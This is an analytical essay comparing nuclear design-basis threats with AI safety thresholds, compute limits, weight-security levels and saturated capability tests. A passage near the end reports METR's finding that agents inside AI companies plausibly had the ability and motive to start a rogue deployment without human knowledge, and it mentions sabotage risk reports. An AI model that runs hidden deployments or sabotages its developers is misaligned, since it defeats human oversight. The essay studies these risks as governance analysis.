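The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains how a country should prepare such a description in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). Intelligence agencies, police, armed forces, computer security centres and plant operators pool what they know about possible attackers, including their motives, numbers, skills, funding and access to insiders. Officials then

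1. screen out attackers who could not cause unacceptable harm or have no apparent wish to;
2. group the rest into a few types, each with a realistic combination of abilities;
3. adjust those abilities for policy reasons, usually upwards for caution and sometimes downwards for cost;
4. tailor the result to particular sites, consult the people affected and issue it.

Much of the detailed guidance is about attackers who might change. Officials should consider credible abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, and be wary of dismissing a capable group because it seems to lack a motive. They shouldn't exclude an attacker because existing defences would stop it, since an operator might then remove those defences. For a new plant, they can assume a stronger attacker than today's, since upgrades cost more once a plant is running.

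The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat description every 12 to 18 months, whereas European operators reassess natural hazards about every ten years. An event anywhere in the world that changes the threat can prompt an earlier review. Since even that may be too slow, the IAEA also suggests agreeing on alert levels in advance, each with extra measures that operators can introduce without waiting for a revised description.

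### The American revisions after 2001

In a 2006 audit, GAO reported that the NRC reviewed the threat twice a year but had revised its description only twice since the late 1970s. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear site that year. In April 2003, in response to the September 2001 attacks, it increased the number of attackers and the size of the bomb, and expanded the list of weapons. Operators had until the end of October 2004 to put new security plans into effect, although the NRC had ordered some other measures in the meantime. The industry put the cost of its security improvements since 2001 at more than $1.2 billion.

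In 2005 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its design basis threat regulation and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, several coordinated teams and help from employees. The revised rule, published as *Design Basis Threat* (2007), added waterborne bombs and cyberattacks. It also removed limits in the old wording, which had referred to four-wheel-drive vehicles, for example, rather than land vehicles of any kind. After a threat review, the NRC can quickly update the details in its restricted documents without amending the public regulation, provided the changes stay within the regulation's scope.

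Drones may test that arrangement. Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, reported that nuclear facilities filed 67 reports of drones over or near their sites between February 2024 and March 2026. In one case, five drones came within 100 feet of a reactor in Louisiana. The flights are unexplained, so they are poor evidence of a planned attack. Still, the public regulation mentions land and water vehicles but not aircraft, and outsiders can't tell whether the restricted documents cover drones. The IAEA's 2021 guide does list drones among the devices officials should consider.

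### Attackers too strong for the operator

Some attackers are too strong for any private guard force to stop. The IAEA advises each country to set a level of attacker ability above which the state, not the operator, is mainly responsible for defence. The design-basis threat stays below that level, though operators may still have to help the state against stronger attackers.

Since 1967, US rules have excused nuclear plant operators from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the Government Accountability Office that the original concern was a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The NRC didn't use this exemption for al-Qaeda in 2003, but it left protection against air attack to airports and airlines. Some commenters on a later rule wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September. The NRC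 disagreed, noting that one official report had counted four separate hijackings rather than one attack by 19 people.

GAO also found that cost appeared to have influenced the NRC's description of the threat. NRC staff dropped some weapons from their draft after the industry objected, partly on the grounds that defending against them would be too expensive. NRC officials said that these changes came from further analysis, not from the objections. The commissioners then left out two weapons that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use, and they had no written criteria for what a private force could reasonably defeat. Some limit on the operator's duty is unavoidable, but officials should keep it separate from their estimate of the threat, because attackers can still use a weapon that the NRC has taken off the list, and someone has to be responsible for stopping them.

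The NRC tests nuclear plants with mock attacks, and GAO said it was moving from testing each plant every eight years to every three. These exercises can reveal weaknesses that no record of past attacks would show, because the mock attackers are looking for them. GAO watched three inspections and judged one plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". In one exercise, it also saw a lapse that may have given the guards advance knowledge of the plan, which would have made the plant look better prepared than it was.

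### Attackers in AI security

AI developers face a similar problem in protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who obtains them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers that it should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
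|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the world's leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

RAND described each class of attacker by the people, time and money it has. An SL4 operation, for example, is comparable to about a hundred people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million.

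Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses these levels in its industry-wide recommendations. Version 3.4, from July 2026, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In both cases, the level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers within such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. The recommended level can therefore rise when a stronger group becomes a plausible attacker, and fall when that group joins a credible regime.

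This is close to a design-basis threat, but it leaves more to the developer's judgement. A regulator with access to intelligence reports gives a nuclear operator its description of the attacker. An AI developer has to decide for itself which attackers are plausible and which regimes are credible, with less information and a commercial interest in the answer. The operator can also leave defence against a foreign army to the government. Under Anthropic's recommendations, a developer whose models could automate AI research should argue that theft of its weights wouldn't significantly help users cause a catastrophe, even if leading states backed them. If one of those states made the theft a top priority, the attack would fall under RAND's SL5, so SL4 would probably be too low unless the state had joined the regime.

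Anthropic also says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its plans include ambitious research into defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. Its lowest tier covers individuals and small teams seeking known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Even for this tier, Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

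### How quickly attackers have changed

Much of the public evidence on attackers comes from AI developers. The 2025 extortion and espionage cases described in the first section came from Anthropic's reports. Jackson and colleagues draw on the same reports for other examples, including North Korean operatives with little coding ability who used AI to hold engineering jobs at large American companies, and people with no knowledge of cryptography who sold ransomware. They also cite reports from Google and OpenAI, and conclude that a sophisticated attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. The FBI, Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency have also warned that attackers use AI to commit fraud, create malware and find software weaknesses. By November 2026, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, counted criminal misuse among the AI risks already causing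 considerable harm.

These reports are good evidence that attackers changed their methods within a year, but poor evidence of how often they attack. A developer can report only the misuse it detects on its own services, and may miss anyone running a downloaded model elsewhere. More reports could mean more attacks or better detection. Companies are also likely to choose striking cases to publish.

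### Does an attacker-based threshold age better?

A capability score is easy to check because anyone with access to the test can rerun it, but the harm that a given score implies can change over time. A threshold based on attackers accounts for the people who would cause that harm, so it should stay valid longer, though that depends on how the policy describes them.

Several companies refer to an attacker's skill or resources in their thresholds for cyberattacks. In the versions that Jackson and colleagues compiled, Amazon's threshold covers a model that would let a "moderately skilled" person find and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities, beyond what other public tools allow. Part of Magic's threshold refers to a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. The meaning of both descriptions will change as AI improves, because a moderately skilled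 person will be able to do more with next year's public tools, and $1 million of computing will also achieve more.

RAND's levels have the same weakness. Suppose a developer's defences would take skilled attackers 100 person-weeks to break, and the developer wants to stop a team of ten working for three weeks, or 30 person-weeks. The defences are more than three times as strong as they need to be. If AI tools double each attacker's productivity every six months, the team will be able to break them after about ten months, even though it still fits the description of ten people working for three weeks. Defenders can use AI too, so the margin shrinks only if attackers gain from it faster than defenders do.

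A threshold based on Anthropic's "strongest plausible" attacker should avoid this problem, because the phrase covers whatever such an attacker can do at the time. But two honest developers could disagree about what that is, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong. An attacker-based threshold is still the better way to decide what safeguards have to withstand, provided that it describes attackers' current abilities and not just their job titles or budgets. Developers would then need realistic mock attacks to check whether the safeguards work, and could use capability tests as one source of evidence about what attackers can do.

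Someone also has to update the description in time. After September 2001, the NRC took 19 months to order a stronger design-basis threat and gave operators another 18 months to prepare for it. In the example above, the developer's defences would have become too weak nine months before the new description was issued.

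## What do AI safety policies hold fixed, and what do they let move?

Anyone who writes an AI threshold has to choose what it will hold constant while the technology changes. OpenAI defines its highest cyber level by the attacks a model can carry out, while lawmakers in California and the EU chose amounts of computation. Other thresholds depend on a comparison with older tools or on the pace of progress. All of these can go out of date, some within about a year.

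Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI announced in August that it would develop the *Preparedness Framework* further (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), but it was still applying the same cyber definition in September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The Google DeepMind wording is from the September 2025 version of its framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it.

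| Threshold | Key wording | Held constant | Can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many "hardened" critical systems | The task | How well defended those systems are |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Tier 2 | Help for novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | The tools used for comparison | Everything else about the world |
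| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | The comparison, for example with the best AI models of 2023 | How scarce the expertise is |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | The kind of user | The comparison, which the clause leaves open |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A comparison without generative AI | Attackers, defences and other tools |
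| Anthropic, AI research | "double the rate of progress", or full substitution for its researchers | A ratio of speeds | The speed before doubling, and the staff and their cost |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training | Computing | What a model trained with that much can do |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers that each developer writes, based mainly on capabilities | The format | The tiers themselves |
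| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Computing | What a model trained with that much can do |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Computing | What a model trained with that much can do |

The two American laws also define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition covers the severity half of a risk threshold but includes no numerical probability.

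### A task the model must be able to do

OpenAI defines its Critical cyber level by what a model can do, regardless of what other tools can do. A model reaches this level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human guidance, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. This threshold is easier to check than one based on harm because the developer doesn't have to estimate how many attackers there are or consider what a rival has released.

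What some of its terms cover still changes over time. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so it stops being one when someone reports it to them. "Hardened" means well defended by the standards of the day. If maintainers use AI to fix the easier flaws, a model whose abilities haven't changed could drop below the Critical level. This is good, because the model would also have become less dangerous.

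The wording of the threshold can stay fixed for years, but only if someone keeps writing new tests for it. OpenAI's Astra model, the first that the company placed at this level, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build attacks from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

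The next level down, called High, covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Anterola and colleagues classify this as a pure capability threshold with no comparison, though the word "existing" arguably adds one. Once cheap public tools have removed a bottleneck, later models can't remove it again, so on a literal reading they would fall below High however capable they were. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that, because it goes on to list specific abilities, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

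Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy mentioned cyber but left the level undecided, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but no result automatically requires stronger safeguards under the policy.

### Better than what?

Many thresholds depend on how much a model adds to what people could do already. The added ability is a difference,

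added chance of success = chance with the model − chance at the baseline

and the result depends on which baseline the developer subtracts. A frozen baseline is the state of the world at a stated date, or with certain tools removed. A moving baseline is whatever people can use at the time of the assessment, including AI models already on the market.

Suppose a small team has a 1% chance of carrying out some attack with the tools of 2021, and a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards when a model adds three percentage points to that chance. Four models then come out, each widely available before the next appears.

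| Model | Chance with tools already available | Chance with the new model | Added to the frozen baseline | Added to the moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Second | 2.5% | 4.5% | 3.5 points | 2 points |
| Third | 4.5% | 7% | 6 points | 2.5 points |
| Fourth | 7% | 9.5% | 8.5 points | 2.5 points |

The second model crosses the threshold if the baseline is frozen. If the baseline moves, no model crosses it, and each developer can truthfully report that its own release made little difference, even though the team's chance of success has grown more than ninefold.

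The moving baseline is useful for showing what one release would change. If an equivalent model is already public, withholding another may prevent very little. Whether a developer should be able to relax its safeguards for that reason is a separate dispute. The Amazon cyber threshold from the previous section uses this kind of comparison, since it covers abilities beyond what other public tools provide.

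A frozen baseline captures the total increase, but it eventually stops distinguishing between models. In the example, every model after the first exceeds the threshold, so the developer needs another threshold to separate the third from the fourth. Testing also gets harder, because researchers can give a control group a search engine and no AI, but they can't remove what participants have already learned from AI, and laboratory suppliers' checks will have changed since 2021. In practice, they would be comparing old tools with new ones under today's conditions.

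Anthropic freezes something narrower, the baseline for its novel-weapons threshold. This threshold concerns chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because this is only an example, a future assessor could choose another date without changing the policy. The threshold for known weapons has no such footnote, so two assessors could disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps just because they used different baselines.

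OpenAI uses both a moving and a fixed baseline in one set of tiers. A model is in Tier 1 for biological and chemical risk if it gives people minimal advantage over publicly available information, and in Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. These definitions were compatible when little had changed since 2021. Now that anyone can download a capable model, a new one could offer almost nothing beyond what is public and still be far more helpful than anything from 2021, which would put it in both tiers. The sensible reading is that the higher tier applies, and OpenAI could easily add that to its policy.

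Another option is to exclude AI from the baseline and let everything else change. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. SB 53 similarly exempts information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a large general-purpose AI model. Developers then can't use one another's models as an excuse, and assessors don't have to reconstruct what the world was like in 2021. This baseline will become harder to apply as more of the public web becomes AI-generated, because assessors won't always be able to tell whether a page would have existed without AI. Still, it seems the best available baseline for deciding whether a kind of model needs safeguards at all.

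### A pace of progress

Anthropic considers its AI-research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automated research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Because of the cost condition, whether models count as full substitutes depends on their price as well as their ability. Suppose a set of models could do all the researchers' work today, but for twenty times the cost of the staff. They wouldn't meet the condition. If the price of running them then fell by three-quarters, they would, even if their abilities hadn't changed. The company's research staff also changes from year to year, so the models have to match a different group of people each time.

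Anthropic defines doubling the pace as making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one. In its example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing and get three times as much out of each unit, so "effective" computing grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace means growing 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold, which makes it a stricter test than it may sound. Making each researcher twice as productive might fall far short, because progress also depends on computing and on experiments that take time to run.

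The pace must also be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose a chip shortage stops computing power from growing, so that progress without AI help would fall from 9-fold to 3-fold a year. If help from AI then brings it back to 9-fold, the pace is double what Anthropic would expect, because one year now brings as much progress as two years at the slower pace (3 × 3 = 9). But it only equals the old record, so the threshold isn't met.

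Anthropic confirmed this reading in July 2026. It argued that if AI's contribution merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the trend could well continue rather than accelerate, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also admitted that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The argument is reasonable for detecting a runaway process, but a pace threshold doesn't limit how capable models become. If effective computing grows 9-fold a year, it grows 729-fold in three years without the pace ever doubling. The planners on the Thames track both the height of the sea and the speed of its rise for a similar reason. To track the level of capability, Anthropic has to rely on its substitution test and its thresholds for weapons and sabotage.

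The baseline for the pace has changed once. The February 2026 version compared the pace with AI progress between 2018 and 2024. Readers pointed out that this could mean the progress of AI itself or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the progress of AI itself. The present wording has no dates and uses the record pace instead. That record can only rise, so a fast year without much AI help would permanently make the threshold harder to reach. The fixed dates in the older wording would have prevented this.

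OpenAI also set its Critical level for AI self-improvement partly by pace, but measured that pace against a fixed date. The model must bring about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. Several generations of improvement might go by before anyone could confirm this, so OpenAI included an earlier sign, an AI agent better than human research scientists. Anthropic deals with the delay by counting a doubling that it "expects" as well as one it observes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic relied on expected progress when it judged the threshold met in November.

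### How a compute threshold drifts

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This standard moves as those models improve. Because it would be hard to apply to every model, lawmakers added a fixed threshold. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual additions and multiplications). SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26.

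The trouble is that developers keep learning to train equally good models with less computing. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a given ability takes 10^26 operations today and that rate continues, then t years from now it will take

10^26 / 6^t

A tenfold drop takes ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.29 years. So after a little over 15 months, a developer could train a model with the same ability and stay under even the EU's lower threshold. The flood odds on the example river take 78 years to change by as much. With slower improvement, such as the threefold a year in Anthropic's example, the same problem would arise later.

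| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold improvement a year | Operations needed, threefold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The sixfold figure is an average, and the computing needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or more slowly. A training threshold also doesn't count the computing people use later to run the model. As the first section described, models got further through a simulated cyberattack when testers gave them a larger budget.

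If training budgets grow, more companies will also cross a fixed compute threshold each year, including some whose models are well behind the leaders. The threshold can therefore become too lax to catch a given ability and too broad to pick out the few most advanced developers, though it was a reasonable match for both purposes around the time it was chosen.

Drift was already a practical matter by late 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes training after the first stage. Someone replying to the post noted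 that, because the claim covers only "most" of the models, the largest may have used more.

A model trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53, so some of the most capable systems of 2026 seem to fall outside the definition. The law still covers a developer that has trained even one model above that threshold, but duties attached to particular frontier models may not apply to its smaller ones. OpenAI similarly notes that an efficiently trained model could fall outside its governance framework, which depends on the legal compute thresholds, but still be subject to its *Preparedness Framework*, which doesn't.

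### Why lawmakers still count operations

A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, but it can't test a model until the model exists, and by then someone could already have stolen or misused it. Counting operations is also easy, and a model can't lower the count by deliberately doing badly on a test.

The laws mostly use the compute threshold to decide who has to assess risks and publish safety rules, not to decide that a model is dangerous. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has some extra work to do. Most small companies and university groups never come near 10^26 operations, so the rules don't apply to them. Other criteria can correct some of the threshold's errors. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as having systemic risk, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model doesn't.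 California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Computing also depends on physical hardware, which makes it attractive for international agreements. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 of them, so finishing in three months would take around 32,000 such chips. Inspectors could probably find a facility of that size. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers will need only about 900 chips to reach the same ability two years later. backslashN raised this worry about proposals that would let algorithmic advances become public on the assumption that governments were monitoring every sufficiently large cluster. But Kaplan regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so monitoring it may slow the leading developers even if it can't stop others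 from catching up.

Compute thresholds are defensible as a first filter, but they measure danger poorly. The serious failure is a capable model that falls below the threshold, because the law may then not require anyone to examine it. To keep the threshold matched to the same level of ability, lawmakers would have to cut it to about a sixth of its value every year. That would steadily bring in smaller developers, many of them making ordinary products, and lawmakers would have to decide how many they were willing to burden.

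Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that limits could instead refer to pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers teach it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Developers would each commit not to go below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has a clear advantage over counting operations, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss without increasing the number of operations. But as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, where models learn much of what makes them useful for science and programming. A limit on loss alone would miss improvements made there. Developers would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

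### Putting the thresholds into one unit

These policies hold different things constant, so a model can cross one company's threshold but not another's. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues try to put the thresholds on a common scale. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the scale is the expected annual harm that AI adds. They calculate it with the formula N × P × h from the first section, using test results as evidence of how much a model raises P. For AI research, instead of estimating harm, they would measure the usual pace of progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. They consider this approach compatible with the wording that all three leading companies use.

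Only the cyber calculation produces a dollar figure. It starts from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but most victims never report. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of that would come from low-skill crime such as phishing and common malware.

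The dollar figure changes a lot with the inputs. The rows below either apply the paper's own sensitivity checks or scale the result in proportion to the cost of cybercrime, as its model does.

| Assumption | Harm added per year by public access | Exposure that would keep it to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion | 1.5% of public access |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
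| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $136 billion | 0.7% |
| AI defences cancel half of the low-skill harm | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
| AI defences cancel all of the low-skill harm | $18.3 billion | 5.5% |

In every row, public access adds more than ten times the $1 billion limit. Anterola and colleagues treat that as their one firm conclusion, but even this depends heavily on the limit chosen. Against a $500 billion baseline, a $1 billion limit allows AI to raise cybercrime by only 0.2%, and almost any model that helps people write convincing emails might do that. They took the $1 billion figure from SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident, while their own total comes mostly from many small crimes over a year. They acknowledge the mismatch, but it is still strange to apply a limit designed for catastrophes to the yearly cost of phishing.

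They also propose a minimum threshold for cyber ability that all companies could share. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the 32-step simulated attack described in the first section using up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). No model managed this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then did it in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, whereas Anthropic had no cyber threshold that applied to Mythos Preview. The shared threshold would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards. Further levels would cover finding unknown flaws without help and breaking into well-defended targets.

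Anterola and colleagues write that this minimum would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because going from no completed attacks to some is a real change in ability. Because the minimum doesn't follow from the harm calculation, it is more robust, but nobody has shown how much harm corresponds to one completed attack.

The proposed statistical rule also has a flaw. To avoid reacting to a single lucky attempt, it triggers safeguards only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the type of interval chosen, this happens whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The rule is therefore the same as requiring at least one completion, and its strictness depends on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering safeguards in ten attempts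 and a 95% chance in sixty. Requiring the lower end to exceed a higher value, such as 1%, would serve the rule's purpose, but someone would have to justify that value.

Fixing the token budget makes results comparable between companies, but it introduces the same kind of drift as a compute threshold. Performance was still improving with larger budgets when the testers stopped at 100 million tokens. If tokens get cheaper, attackers will be able to afford more and longer attempts than the test allows.

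For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues couldn't derive a minimum. An attack has several stages, and AI mainly helps where the obstacle is information. If a team already had a 50% chance of getting through such a stage, even perfect help could only double its overall chance of success. Other stages depend on materials and hands-on skill, for which there are few good tests. Treating each stage as a single obstacle can also make an attack look harder than it is. If a team can try three independent routes through one stage, each with a 10% chance of working, its chance of getting through is 27%. The calculation shows which measurements are missing, including some at the stages with the gravest consequences.

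A shared minimum would also need someone to enforce it. Outsiders could already rerun the simulated attack, but they would need a company's records to check how well its safeguards reduce exposure. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, but not for falling short of a standard shared with other companies.

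## Have fixed AI thresholds kept their meaning?

In 2026, AI models reached or came close to several of the thresholds that companies had written into their policies, and three problems became apparent. First, a test can saturate, which means that the best models score too high for the test to show how capable they are. Evaluators then need a harder test. Second, a threshold's wording can be so ambiguous that even a perfect test wouldn't settle whether a model has crossed it. Third, a threshold can work as written but give too little warning for the developer to prepare safeguards, so it needs an earlier trigger.

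### The threshold Anthropic struggled to rule out

At the start of 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given a similar warning about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

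Part of the difficulty is the word "fully". Suppose an entry-level researcher's job has 20 kinds of task, and a model completes each kind 95% of the time. If its failures are independent, it will complete all 20 without help only 36% of the time. One assessor might call this nearly full automation, while another might say the model hasn't automated the job because it usually needs help. Further testing would measure the 95% more precisely but wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

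Anthropic responded to the doubt by publishing a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway. It had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible because it meant that less depended on a judgement the company didn't fully trust.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and began publishing broader risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the way it divided up the questions, and because people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Sample size matters because, if all 20 respondents in a hypothetical staff survey said that a model can't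 replace a junior colleague, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still disagree at the usual 95% confidence level. Even the majority could be wrong.

METR's criticism shows how much discretion a company has when deciding a close case on this kind of evidence, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic soon corrected the new policy too, clarifying the AI-research threshold in April and revising the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May "to better track the threat model of concern". By November, nine months after the Opus 4.6 decision, it had judged the new AI-research threshold met. Because the wording had changed in between, comparing the two decisions reveals little about how far the models had advanced.

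### The longest tasks on METR's scale

METR also measures how long a task an AI model can handle, and here the difficulty was with the test. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

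chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert takes to do a task, and k sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

On 8 May 2026, METR published an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had explained in March that the task set contains only about 230 tasks, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours.

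The formula shows why this is a problem. If k is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon succeeds on 67% of them. If the set contained ten tasks of about that length, the measured success rate would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, roughly as large as the gap between the two models. Running each task more times helps only a little, because the result depends heavily on which tasks METR happened to include. Of the tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

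METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. For an estimate of 16 hours, the interval would run from 8 to 32 hours, and its upper end would be longer than any task in the set. Fitting a different reasonable curve can also lower the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35%, which would turn 16 hours into about 10.

A saturated test can still show whether a model has passed some thresholds. If a policy called for stronger safeguards at a four-hour horizon, METR's results would leave little doubt that Mythos Preview had passed that threshold, but they couldn't show whether it had passed a 40-hour one.

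Other evidence for such long tasks is thin. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's results, cites Anthropic's finding that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, and concludes that the model's horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. That may be right, but a model with only a 20% chance of completing each task would complete at least two of the three about one time in ten.

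Evaluators can build longer tasks, but only slowly. A commenter in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimated that timing people on just part of the existing task set is several researcher-years of work. The commenter expected the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length and the results to become less informative, partly because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. Testing also takes METR at least one to two weeks per model, and in May it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

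METR has also tried assessing a specific danger directly. Its *Progress Report* (2026) examines the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. This approach isn't limited by the length of the longest available test task, but two assessors could disagree about what is plausible, as they could about full automation.

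### The UK's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem with its cyber tests, and harder tests didn't solve it for long. The Institute builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get in attacking them. The 32-step attack described in the first section takes place on one of these, The Last Ones, which the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours to complete. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model later succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the April version had failed to complete, in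 three of ten attempts.

These networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The Institute warned in April that undefended networks would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
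|---|---|---|
| Defences | Weak | Hardened, with automated protection but no human defenders |
| Way in | The designers planted one | The designers planted none |
| First success announced | April 2026 | December 2026 |
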